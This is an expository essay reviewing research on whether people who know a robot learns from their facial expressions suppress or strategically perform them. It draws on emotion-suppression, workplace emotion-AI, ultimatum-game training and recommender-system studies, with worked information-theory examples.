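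A wristband that measures skin conductance could help show that a teacher who hides her expression is reacting to something, but arousal doesn't reveal whether she is delighted or appalled. The evidence for the arousal itself is also less uniform than Gross's results suggest. In a 1981 experiment, people who kept a neutral face during films were less aroused than people who reacted naturally. Gross notes that only the neutral-faced group knew about the video camera, one of several differences that could explain the result.

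### How much leaks out

Suppression would matter less if hidden reactions always left a trace. Charles Darwin suggested in 1872 that people can't completely hold back some of the facial movements that go with emotion. He also suggested that people can't produce some of these movements at will, and ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) call the two ideas together the inhibition hypothesis. Leakage refers to the traces that still show when a person tries to hide a reaction.

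Porter and ten Brinke (2008), in *Reading Between the Lies*, tested how common these traces are. They showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral images. Participants responded to some images with their real expression, and to others by faking an emotion, keeping a neutral face, or masking what they felt with a different emotion. The researchers examined 697 expressions frame by frame, with about five seconds of video for each.

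Every participant showed an emotion that didn't fit the intended expression at least once, but each person made many expressions, so this is weak evidence that a decoder would work. The extra slips also came from masking. People blinked less often when they kept their faces neutral, whereas Gross and Levenson's participants blinked more when they hid their disgust, so a decoder couldn't rely on blinking either.

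Popular accounts of lie detection emphasize microexpressions, flashes of emotion that last between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second. Porter and ten Brinke found them in only 2% of the expressions and 22% of the people they studied, and each appeared in only the upper or lower half of the face. An ordinary camera recording 30 frames a second would capture the shortest ones in about one frame. Li and colleagues' museum software, which measured faces less often, could have missed them. A faster camera would help little because microexpressions are so rare.

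The longer slips would be more useful, but a decoder would have to notice when two parts of a face show different emotions. If a teacher smiles to hide her annoyance and her brow lowers for half a second, a decoder that gives one answer for the whole clip will probably classify it by the smile, which is larger and lasts longer. Training a decoder to detect the annoyance would require recordings of people hiding reactions that the researchers already know about. Untrained viewers of Porter and ten Brinke's recordings were only slightly better than chance at spotting the deceptive expressions. Ten Brinke and colleagues argue that people leak more emotion when the stakes are high, and a teacher hiding mild boredom with a robot has little at stake.

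### Workers whose employers read their faces

Some employers already use software that infers emotions from workers' faces or voices, so these workers have some experience of what people teaching a robot would face after disclosure. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* describes a journalist who ran one such program on herself during a meeting with her boss. It rated her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested". These are good impressions to give a boss, and the program could not detect whether she was acting. Tech Brew reports that the European Union banned such software at work in 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, and that the United States has no federal equivalent.

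For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers, six of whom knew that software at work was inferring their emotions. One was a schoolteacher whose employer analyzed her face and voice during online lessons. When she disagreed with an automated lesson plan, she controlled her face and lowered her voice so that her employer wouldn't know. Her employer had warned that teachers who didn't express themselves the right way might lose their jobs. Another of the six, who worked in customer service, was prompted to smile more when the software rated her as not perky enough.

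The other nine workers imagined how they would feel about such software. One said that people think she is stoic or upset when she is happy. She feared that software would make the same mistake, and that she would have to perform happiness to be read correctly. Teachers with naturally still faces might likewise exaggerate their expressions once they are told that the robot is learning from them, because they want it to understand them.

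Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 American adults about the same kind of software for *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023). About 30 of them (7.6%) said they would change their behaviour to suit it. One would "fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software", and another expected to put so much energy into acting normal, even alone in the office, that work would suffer. The researchers asked about benefits and concerns, so these respondents brought up changing their behaviour unprompted, and more might have agreed if asked.

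Neither study observed what people did. The schoolteacher described her own past behaviour, which is better evidence than a prediction, but nobody compared her face before and after she learned about the software. Corvite and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether people would act as they predicted. According to an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, workers "report" being distracted by trying to get favourable readings from the software, but the survey it describes presented hypothetical scenarios. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen hope to study masking at work directly, because they believe software can reliably tell a felt smile from a polite one by the muscles around the eyes. Krumhuber and Manstead found that people can fake the eye crinkle, which makes this doubtful.

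Teachers in a laboratory have weaker reasons to hide their feelings than workers do, because an employer can also punish a worker for what her face shows, and a robot can't punish its teacher. Someone who trains a warehouse robot for her employer might have the same reasons as a laboratory teacher and also fear punishment, particularly if her manager can see the recordings.

### Quiet teachers

Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, studied how people react to mistakes by a robot they have taught. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, by performing it one limb at a time. The robot then danced what it had learned and asked whether it was right, and the teacher answered "affirmative" or "negative". The researchers had programmed the robot to make a mistake, and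 it made others by accident. They told the teachers that the study was about how well people could teach a robot, because they worried that teachers who knew its real purpose would behave differently. When the researchers asked afterwards, nobody had guessed it.

Three of the teachers hardly reacted, even to mistakes they pointed out afterwards. They mostly stood still, and the researchers found it very hard to predict their answers. The most expressive teacher reacted more than twice as much as the average, and their answers were easy to predict. While the robot danced, another teacher frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, and then answered "affirmative".

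The frowning teacher said the dance was correct, and it isn't clear whether the frown or the answer was right. The teacher may have seen a mistake and let it pass, since Hayes and colleagues saw teachers willingly ignore mistakes to get on with the task. Or the robot may have danced correctly while the teacher was bored, or annoyed about something else. Four of the 11 teachers partly blamed themselves for the robot's failures, so some frowns may have been about the teacher's own dancing. Hayes and colleagues counted a dance as wrong only if the teacher said so, which means that these frowns would count as reactions to a correct dance.

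Across all the teachers, frowns were about two and a half times as common when the robot got a limb wrong as when it got it right (0.53 against 0.21 per limb). Smiles were also about twice as common when it got a limb wrong (0.15 against 0.07). Hayes and colleagues nevertheless associate smiles with correct dances in their discussion, perhaps because the first mistake amused some teachers, who then stopped smiling. With only 11 people, they did no statistical tests.

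Some teachers may have been holding back. Four thought they had taught well because they had been patient, which may mean they hid some irritation. Three told the researcher they had been frustrated. Three teachers' faces barely moved, but Hayes and colleagues do not report whether these were the same teachers, and did not try to code emotions. The teachers whose faces barely moved may have been hiding frustration or may not have felt any.

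### Mistakes that people reported but didn't show

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had forty people each hold six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Here the robot did the teaching, and its script made it interrupt, say too much or too little, or make irrelevant comments. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, which showed whether they had noticed one. People reported mistakes in about 27% of 2,600 exchanges.

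The researchers' best model scored 0.48 at recognizing these mistakes from video, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model of the same design scored 0.78 on short internet clips of people who looked obviously confused or neutral, so the method could recognize clear expressions. Seventeen people then watched 20 of the conversation clips without sound and were right about 56% of them on average. Always answering "no mistake" would have been right 70% of the time, because 14 of the 20 clips contained none. The viewers' answers agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

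People had therefore noticed mistakes that neither software nor other people could see in their faces. In contrast, the coffee robot's customers reacted visibly to nearly every error. Janssens and colleagues point out that their robot's mistakes had no immediate consequences and that people probably expected them, whereas the coffee robot's errors could leave a customer without coffee. They also ask whether the button reduced people's visible feedback. Someone about to report a mistake by button may feel no need to frown at it, which would not be suppression because there would be no reaction to hold back.

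They also suggest that people may have stopped showing reactions because the robot never responded. One of the dance teachers tried changing the tone of "affirmative", and concluded from the robot's lack of response that it didn't really understand. If that is the reason, disclosure might make people more expressive by telling them that the robot can use their reactions. Their faces may also have become less expressive simply because expressions fade during a session.

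### How to tell whether a teacher is holding back

Neither robot study proves suppression, because neither measured whether people felt a reaction and tried to hide it. After the film, Gross asked his students how far they agreed that they had tried not to feel anything, that they had felt emotions but tried to hide them, and that they had reacted completely spontaneously. The students he had asked to hide their feelings agreed most strongly with the second statement. Robot researchers could ask teachers the same questions, preferably while the teachers watch a recording of the moments when the robot failed.

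Such answers would miss any suppression that teachers don't notice, and a polite teacher might not admit that she hid her annoyance. Skin conductance and finger pulse would help check the answers. If these measures jumped when the robot made a mistake but the teacher's face stayed still, she probably felt something she didn't show. This could still be her normal way of reacting. People with inexpressive faces often have stronger bodily reactions than expressive people, and Gross warns that this doesn't prove they are suppressing anything.

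Researchers would also need to randomly assign teachers to know or not know that the robot reads their faces, and record each teacher beforehand. If disclosure causes suppression, informed teachers should show less facial expression than they did before, and less than uninformed teachers, while their bodies react to mistakes as strongly as before. Researchers should ask about hiding feelings only at the end, because asking midway would reveal to the uninformed teachers that their faces matter.

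## Strategic feedback: reacting in order to steer the learner

Strategic feedback is any reaction that a teacher chooses for its expected effect on what the learner does next. For example, a teacher might hold back a laugh so that the robot won't take it for praise. An exaggerated smile, a hidden frown or an ordinary nod can also be strategic, depending on the teacher's aim. A show of delight isn't strategic if she makes it only because she enjoys performing.

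A teacher's strategic feedback is cooperative if she reacts to help the robot learn its task well, and self-serving if she reacts to get her own way or to look good. The two hardly differ when the robot's only purpose is to please her, because its task is then to give her what she wants. They differ more when somebody else sets the task or shares the robot, or when she wants something other than a well-trained robot, such as the researcher's good opinion. Smiling at every mistake to seem kind is self-serving in this sense, even if most people wouldn't call it selfish.

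The best evidence on how people behave when they know a machine is learning from them comes from choices and clicks, not faces.

### Bargaining with an AI in training

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

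In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 players that their answers would train an AI they would face in a second session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Players who thought they were training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01), but the two groups treated higher offers alike.

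This strategy could be self-serving. Players earned a bonus of 5% of what they won in one randomly chosen round, and the researchers promised 15% in the second session. Rejecting a $2 offer therefore cost a player at most 10 cents, while an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could add 45 cents to the later bonus.

The researchers tested this explanation in a second experiment with more than 300 new players. They told some players that the AI they were training would only face other people. These players rejected unfair offers about as often as players who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more than players who were not told about any training. So personal gain can't be the whole explanation, although the sums were small enough that rejecting an unfair offer cost players little.

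In every round, only the players who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". This is a flaw in the design, because the picture may have made them feel watched, and people who feel watched may act on principle more often. The reminder also appeared in every round, whereas most disclosures come only once, at the start.

Treiman and colleagues also did not tell players how the AI would learn. A rejected $2 offer could teach an AI either to be fair or to find the lowest offer people will accept. The players had to act on a guess, as a teacher does when she learns that a robot is "using" her face.

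Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments with the same general result. The researchers also invited players back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI earlier kept playing as they had before, and the researchers concluded that they had formed a habit. Another possible explanation is that people like to be consistent. In either case, a teacher who is used to reacting for the robot's benefit may continue after the robot stops learning from the camera, and her original reactions may not return at once.

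It is harder to say whether the players were being strategic. Nobody asked them about their motives, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a university report on the research. Kool suggested that the experiment might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without any thought for the future. The persistence of the behaviour fits this suggestion, since rejecting an offer cannot influence an AI that has stopped learning.

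In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed what the AI was learning. Players now believed they were training an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make to it in a later session. A player who expected to make those offers could benefit by accepting everything, because she would collect the money now and teach the AI to accept her own unfair offers later. Across three experiments, players rejected unfair offers instead. The researchers take this to mean that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. But someone who wanted the AI to refuse bad deals could also have rejected them after careful thought, so the experiments are better evidence against greed than against deliberation.

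### Listeners who knew what the algorithm counted

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, wrote down what it means to be strategic towards a system that learns from behaviour. A user receives a recommendation Z, such as a song, responds with some behaviour B, such as listening to the end, and gets a payoff U from the combination. A naive user looks no further than the present song and picks

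B = argmax U(Z, B)

A strategic user has a belief about how the algorithm turns her behaviour into later recommendations. She picks the way of behaving that gives her the highest expected total over all T recommendations:

argmax E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

Someone who enjoys a cheesy song but doesn't want twenty more may skip it to get a better playlist. If there is only one recommendation, this strategic user behaves the same way as a naive user, who reacts only to how much they like the song. Researchers can detect strategy without knowing what anyone really likes by changing what people believe about the algorithm, or whether they expect it to affect them later. A strategic user's behaviour may change in response, while a naive user's would stay the same.

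Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. It played songs at random, whatever the listeners did. Before the second session, the researchers told some listeners that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new. Separately, they promised half the listeners personal recommendations at the end. The other half thought the study was about the tastes of people in general.

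Listeners who were told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. Listeners who were told nothing fell in between, so those told about listening time used the buttons less than usual, even though nobody had mentioned the buttons to them. The promise of recommendations led to 3.6 more likes and dislikes per person and three more songs skipped within five seconds, as if people were hurrying through the songs to give the algorithm more to work with.

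Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign that listeners who expected recommendations adapted more to the algorithm than those who didn't, as they should have if better recommendations were the only motive. People with nothing to gain also gave the algorithm the kind of information they thought it wanted. They may have wanted their tastes to be represented in the overall picture, or they may have been following what sounded like an instruction. The researchers argue that obedience can't explain everything, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of controls that nobody had mentioned, such as pausing and jumping ahead in a song.

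People who were told that listening time mattered did not listen for longer on average. They seemed to vary their listening more, staying with some songs and leaving others early, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Of everything the player recorded, listening time is the most like a facial expression, because people listen for their own pleasure and the information is a by-product. Listening time changed less than button use, which is mildly encouraging for robots that read faces, though a five-minute session leaves little room to listen longer.

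Afterwards, 53% of listeners said that they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between the sessions, and nearly half described doing something similar on services such as Spotify. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them. Others browsed in private windows or kept separate accounts for different moods. A person living with a robot could do the same with her facial expressions, for example by holding back a laugh at a joke she enjoyed so that the robot doesn't repeat it every morning.

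People also adapt to machines that judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examines how candidates present themselves when they think an AI is assessing them. People made themselves look more analytical because they believed that AI particularly values analytical characteristics. The research included twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025). People used this strategy to look good, based on a belief about the machine that may be false.

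Teachers can feel judged even though their role is to judge the robot, which gives them less reason to worry about its opinion of them. The dance teachers, for example, partly blamed themselves when their robot failed. A teacher who feels judged and believes that machines prefer calm, rational people may keep a calmer face for a robot than for a child. This is only a guess, because Goergen and colleagues did not study faces.

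### From clicks to faces

These experiments show that many people will change what they do for a machine that learns from them. They are much weaker evidence of how far people would change their facial expressions, which are harder to control than a button press. Players in the ultimatum game saw each offer for two seconds before they could answer, and then had unlimited time. The EMPATHIC observers' nods and frowns tended to come sooner. By the time a teacher has worked out which expression would help the robot, her first reaction may already be over. She can still smile afterwards, so strategic feedback may often add to a spontaneous reaction instead of replacing it.

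Disclosure changed the behavior of the bargainers and the music listeners, but not of the people who trained Knox and colleagues' Tetris learner by key press. A likely reason is that the Tetris teachers were grading the game in either case, so disclosure gave them no new use for the keys. People normally accept an offer to earn money and listen to a song for pleasure, and once they learn that these acts also teach a machine, the new purpose can compete with the old one. Facial expressions also have ordinary uses, such as sharing a joke or hiding annoyance from a researcher, so in this respect they resemble the bargaining and the music listening more than the Tetris key presses.

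### Praise for what comes next

Teachers who give feedback on purpose use it to guide the learner's next action as well as to grade what it has done, and a teacher who knows about the camera may start to use her face in the same way. The best-known evidence is *Teachable robots* (2008), in which Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal reported how people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake. Teachers used a mouse to give positive or negative reward, which they could attach to a particular object in the kitchen. Although the instructions described reward as feedback on what the robot had done, many people rewarded objects it had not yet touched, to get it to pick them up next.

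The teachers also gave more praise than criticism, even early in training when the robot was mostly getting things wrong. Thomaz and Breazeal thought people might be using praise to motivate the robot, as they would with a child. But praise can't motivate a simulated robot, and praising a mistake makes a standard reinforcement learner more likely to repeat it. When the researchers gave teachers a separate way to point the robot towards an object, the robot learned faster. In the robotic dinosaur study, people who spoke while the robot was still choosing a building were guiding its choice by voice, as these teachers had with the mouse.

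Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested a related idea in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A reward used as reinforcement makes the learner want to repeat whatever earned it. A reward used as communication tells the learner what the teacher has in mind, and works only if the learner considers why the teacher gave it. Suppose a teacher rewards progress towards a door by giving +2 for each step closer and −1 for each step back. A learner that only wants reward can step back and forth forever, gaining a point per round trip, and never reach the door. A learner that takes the +2 to mean "yes, this way" walks straight there. In three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use rewards and punishments as communication.

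If teachers treat their smiles as messages too, the size of a smile may depend on how much they think the learner needs the feedback. A teacher might beam when a struggling robot finally picks up a cup and hardly react the fiftieth time, although she is just as pleased with the result. A decoder that estimates the value of each event from her face would infer that picking up cups had become less worthwhile. Her reactions would fade just as Candon and colleagues observed, but for a different reason, because the robot no longer needed the feedback. She would react strongly again if it made a new mistake.

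### Literal and pedagogic teachers

A robot that learns from people has to assume something about whether they are trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person literal if she simply pursues her own goal, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions so that a robot watching her will infer that goal. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

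In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and wants to find out whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees somebody on the pavement, it should therefore be much more confident that the grass is forbidden if she is teaching, because she would otherwise have walked on the grass.

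The same reasoning applies to faces. Suppose a robot puts a cup on the table, and the teacher either is happy with cups there or wants them all on the shelf. The robot starts by treating these two goals as equally likely. The teacher can smile or keep a still face. A literal teacher smiles half the time if she is happy with the table, because people don't always smile when they are satisfied, and never smiles if she wants the shelf.

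After a smile, the robot can be certain that the table is fine. After a still face, a literal robot uses Bayes' rule:

P(table is fine | still face) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = ⅓

A pedagogic teacher who is happy with the table knows that a smile will settle the matter, whereas a still face leaves a literal robot only one-third sure that the table is fine. In a simple version of Milli and Dragan's model, she chooses each reaction in proportion to how sure it makes that robot of the truth. Her odds of smiling are therefore 1 to ⅓, so she smiles three times in four. If she wants the shelf, she still never smiles. A pedagogic robot that sees a still face then calculates

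P(table is fine | still face) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × 1) = ⅕

If the robot loses 4 points for acting on a wrong guess and 1 point for asking the teacher a question, it should ask whenever the less likely goal has more than a one-in-four chance of being right. So after a still face, the literal robot asks, and the pedagogic robot moves the cup to the shelf without asking. The average number of points lost per cup depends on both the robot and the teacher.

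| | Literal teacher | Pedagogic teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row shows how often the robot asks a question. It asks one each time the teacher keeps a still face, which happens for three in four cups with a literal teacher and five in eight with a pedagogic teacher. The pedagogic robot never asks, but it misreads a third of a literal teacher's still faces and a fifth of a pedagogic teacher's.

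If a robot treats a pedagogic teacher as literal, it loses an eighth of a point per cup by asking unnecessary questions. It loses a quarter of a point if it treats a literal teacher as pedagogic, because it mistakes the absence of a smile for disapproval when she is only being undemonstrative. It would lose the same amount by ignoring her face and asking about every cup.

Milli and Dragan proved that these four pairings rank in the same order whatever the numbers. The proof has three steps. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to her. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because she has improved her behaviour with that robot in mind. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is the best response to her. So a literal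 robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

They also tested this on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people moved through a grid whose coloured tiles were safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points of a second person who would learn by watching them, and this group tended to visit more of the safe colours and go over safe tiles several times. These detours resemble exaggeration, since they made the route clearer but less direct.

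As the theory predicts, the worst inferences came from a pedagogic robot watching people who weren't teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance. Only 70% of these people behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. That was still better than the literal robot's, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a more accurate model of human behavior did not help. This counts against the argument in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) that robots could learn faster by assuming that people are teaching them, as people do with one another.

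The tile experiment studied routes rather than reactions, and its second participant was a human rather than a robot, but the result is still useful for building decoders. Cui and colleagues' decoder learned from observers who didn't know its purpose, so it is close to a literal robot. Using it with teachers who know about the camera and want to help is the less harmful of the two mistakes. The more harmful one is to train a decoder on teachers who perform for the camera, then use it on people who have forgotten about the camera. Such a decoder has learned to associate every success with a smile, so it would count an ordinary still face against the robot.

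### One teacher and a robot that others share

Milli and Dragan's proof assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome, but a self-serving teacher may not. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a system adapts to people's reactions may deliberately change their own to manipulate it. They think this could do harm if the robot works among other people, and give the example of a hospital robot that tries to move through busy walkways without disrupting anyone.

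Suppose a nurse finds the robot noisy and has heard that it learns from faces. She scowls whenever it passes her desk, and the robot starts taking another corridor, past rooms where patients are trying to rest. Nobody frowns at it there, because the patients are behind closed doors. The robot now sees fewer negative reactions, but it causes more disruption. The nurse might not think of this as manipulation, since she really does dislike the noise and is only showing it more than she would if the robot couldn't learn from her reaction.

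In the cup example, one person could distort what the robot learns for a whole household. She might want cups within reach on the table, whatever the others prefer, and smile every time the robot puts one there. Either kind of robot would conclude that the table is fine. If the household wants the shelf half the time, the robot would lose an average of 2 points per cup, twice what it would lose by ignoring faces and asking. Averaging over many people's reactions would dilute hers, but only if the others are there to react, and the person who spends the most time near a robot has the most chances to train it.

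People have steered shared learning systems on purpose before. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and anti-Semitic, and Microsoft took it down within 16 hours. Most players in the ultimatum game gave up money to steer the system in a kinder direction. But Treiman told WashU that other people might have different agendas. A hospital robot would meet those people along with everyone else.

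## Does telling the teacher destroy the information in the cue?

Telling teachers that a robot learns from their faces could make their faces useless to it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The cue is valuable because the teacher did not produce it for the learner.
2. Teachers who know that the learner uses the cue will produce it on purpose.
3. The deliberate cue replaces the spontaneous one and does not merely add to it.
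4. The learner cannot get the lost information in any other way.

If all four are true, the learner permanently loses information when teachers are told, but each is only partly true. Informed teachers probably make it easier for the learner to find out what they would have told it anyway, and harder to find out anything else. Whether this leaves the learner worse off depends mostly on what other feedback it gets.

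### Why an unintended cue is worth having

Cues that teachers don't produce for the learner take no effort, so they may continue after people have tired of pressing buttons. They can also reveal things that the teacher wouldn't report. One of the dance teachers frowned, sighed and frowned again at the robot, then answered "affirmative". A robot that relied only on the answer would have missed whatever caused the frowns.

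Spontaneous expressions take no extra effort and can reveal mistakes in a teacher's answers. A teacher who makes faces on purpose gives up both advantages, but the first is easier to replace, because she can go back to the button if she gets tired of smiling for the robot. If her frowns used to contradict her answers and she now makes her face match them, the robot loses its only evidence that something was wrong.

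The best support for the first premise comes from the people who watched the simulated bus. They didn't know they were teaching, yet a decoder could rank the three rewards from their faces better than chance. But their spontaneous smiles were no more likely to follow good events than bad ones. The user of the simulated artificial hand made faces on purpose, and this saved her most of her button presses. So a cue can be informative whether it is spontaneous or deliberate, as long as it varies with the teacher's evaluation. Its origin matters in a narrower way, because only an unintended cue can reveal what the teacher would not choose to send.

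### Bits per reaction

A decoder's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a learner can find out from a teacher's reactions, because guessing already gets half of them right. Mutual information is a better guide. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a teacher's face has no connection to her evaluation, the mutual information between them is 0. If she approves half the time and her face always shows whether she approves, it is 1 bit.

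Suppose half of all key presses are positive, and a decoder reads positive and negative presses equally well, getting a share p of them right. The mutual information between its reading and the key is then

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This formula converts the accuracies from the museum experiment in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* into bits.

| Condition | Presses read correctly | Bits per reaction |
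|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% | 0.08 |
| Face instruction | 70% | 0.12 |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 0.16 |
| Leaderboard and face instruction | 78% | 0.24 |

Accuracy rises by only 12 points from the top of the table to the bottom, but the information triples. The decoder was better at identifying one key than the other, and correcting for this lowers the figures slightly, to 0.07, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.22. If each reaction were independent evidence about the same event, a learner would need at least 14 reactions from the keys-only teachers to match the information in one key press, and at least five from the teachers with both the leaderboard and the instruction. The figures are a minimum for the information in the faces, since a better decoder might find more in the same recordings.

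### What the face adds to the button

All these bits measure information about the key press. The researchers counted a reading as correct if it matched the key the teacher was pressing, and a learner that receives the key press already has that information. If a teacher's face always matched her key, a perfect decoder would get 1 bit from every reaction, but a learner that already had the key press would gain nothing from the camera.

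What matters is how much the learner can find out from the face once it knows which key the teacher pressed. If E is her evaluation, B the button and F her face, then

I(E; B and F) = I(E; B) + I(E; F | B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the information in the face beyond the button.

This term may have little to do with how accurate the face is on its own, as an invented example shows. Suppose two teachers each approve of half of what the robot does, and each presses the key that matches her real opinion 90% of the time. Otherwise, she slips or is being kind to the robot. The key alone gives the learner 0.53 bits of information about her opinion. One teacher makes her face match her key, and the other reacts without thinking about the key.

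| Teacher | Face matches her opinion | Bits from the face alone | Bits beyond the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes her face match her key | 90% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Reacts without thinking about the key | 66% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The 0.03 figure assumes that errors in her face and her key presses are independent. It would be higher if her face tended to be right when her key press was wrong, as might happen when she is being kind. The first teacher's face is far more accurate, but it adds no information for a learner that already has her key presses.

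The museum researchers could not measure what teachers' faces conveyed beyond their keypresses, because the keys were the only record of what teachers thought. Telling teachers to make matching faces raised accuracy, but it could have left the learner with more or less of this extra information. Deliberate faces would be most useful from teachers who have stopped pressing keys, because the faces would then not duplicate a keypress. But the museum teachers made their faces as they pressed, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep making faces after they stopped pressing.

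Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, came closer to measuring what faces add to explicit answers. They analysed webcam recordings of 194 people who each played two games of Space Invaders alongside a computer-controlled player. The computer came over to help while it still had its own enemies to shoot in one game, and only after it had finished in the other. After each game, people rated the computer on qualities such as how helpful or annoying it was, and at the end they said which version they preferred, if either. The researchers did not ask anyone to be expressive, because they thought this would tire people.

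They then trained four standard kinds of classifier to predict each person's preference, first from the ratings alone and then from the ratings plus face, head and eye movements. They measured performance with a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Random guessing in proportion to how often each preference occurred scored 0.33.

| Classifier | Ratings only | Ratings and nonverbal behaviour |
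|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Three of the four classifiers improved a little when the data included nonverbal behaviour, which is modest evidence that people's faces and movements contained information that their ratings did not. But the table shows each classifier's best score over several ways of preparing the data, and there were many more ways to prepare it with nonverbal behaviour included, so a high score by luck was also more likely. The classifiers also had to predict the preferences people stated, so one that detected a dislike from someone's face would have lost points if she had kept that dislike to herself.

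### An invented teacher

Suppose a robot arm hands a cook her ingredients. Half the time it brings the wrong one, and she readily points this out. Half the time, whether or not the ingredient is right, it also comes close enough to her face to make her uneasy. She doesn't mention this, perhaps because it seems silly or because she has never put it into words. Once she learns that the robot reads her face, she starts to smile for right ingredients and frown for wrong ones, and her unease no longer shows.

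The accuracies in this example are invented. The figures for her judgement are the lowest and highest from the museum. The highest came from teachers who had a leaderboard as well as the instruction.

| What the robot tries to read | Correct before she knows | Correct after she knows | Change in bits | Misreadings per 100 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it brought the right ingredient | 66% | 78% | +0.16 | From 34 to 22 |
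| Whether the arm made her uneasy | 60% | 50% | −0.03 | From 40 to 50 |

Measured in bits, the robot gains more than five times as much information as it loses. But the gain and loss are nearly equal when counted in misreadings, with 12 fewer about the ingredient and 10 more about her unease. This is because the information a decoder provides grows roughly with the square of how far its accuracy is above chance. A decoder that is right 60% of the time provides very few bits, yet it makes ten fewer mistakes per hundred than guessing would.

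If the cook has no button, telling her that the robot is learning from her helps the robot as long as misreading her unease is no more than 1.2 times as bad as misreading her judgement. If it is twice as bad, telling her makes the robot worse off. A cook whose hands are covered in dough might well prefer a robot that reliably fetches the right thing, even if it sometimes comes too close.

If the teacher also has a button and presses it accurately, the robot already knows whether it brought the right ingredient. The 0.16 bits then add nothing, so the robot only loses information through disclosure. Disclosure therefore does the most damage to a robot that uses the face to check or supplement good explicit feedback, and the least to one that uses the face in place of a button.

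### How many teachers would perform?

Some evidence supports the premise that informed teachers will produce the cue on purpose. The museum teachers moved their faces more when the researchers told them their expressions counted. *React to This! How Humans Challenge Interactive Agents using Nonverbal Behaviors* (2024) lists what people did to test an interactive agent, including 25 smiles and 23 frowns. They also mimed crying, three times by rubbing their eyes and three times by tracing a tear down their cheek with a finger, and twice someone pulled down the corner of their mouth by hand. People evidently enjoy putting on expressions for a machine that may react to them. But these people were trying to find out what the agent could do, and a teacher busy with a task has less time to put on expressions.

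Other evidence suggests that many teachers would perform only occasionally or not at all. Gross's students knew that he was filming them and still showed plenty of disgust. People who learned that a music player took into account how long they listened did not listen longer on average. The museum experiment can't settle the question, because the researchers asked people to make the expressions.

Even occasional performance can remove much of the information in the cue. Suppose the cook performs in three handovers out of ten, and the robot can't tell which. It then reads her unease correctly 57% of the time, down from 60%, but the information halves, from 0.03 to about 0.014 bits. If the robot could tell when she was performing, it could ignore those reactions and lose only three tenths of the information.

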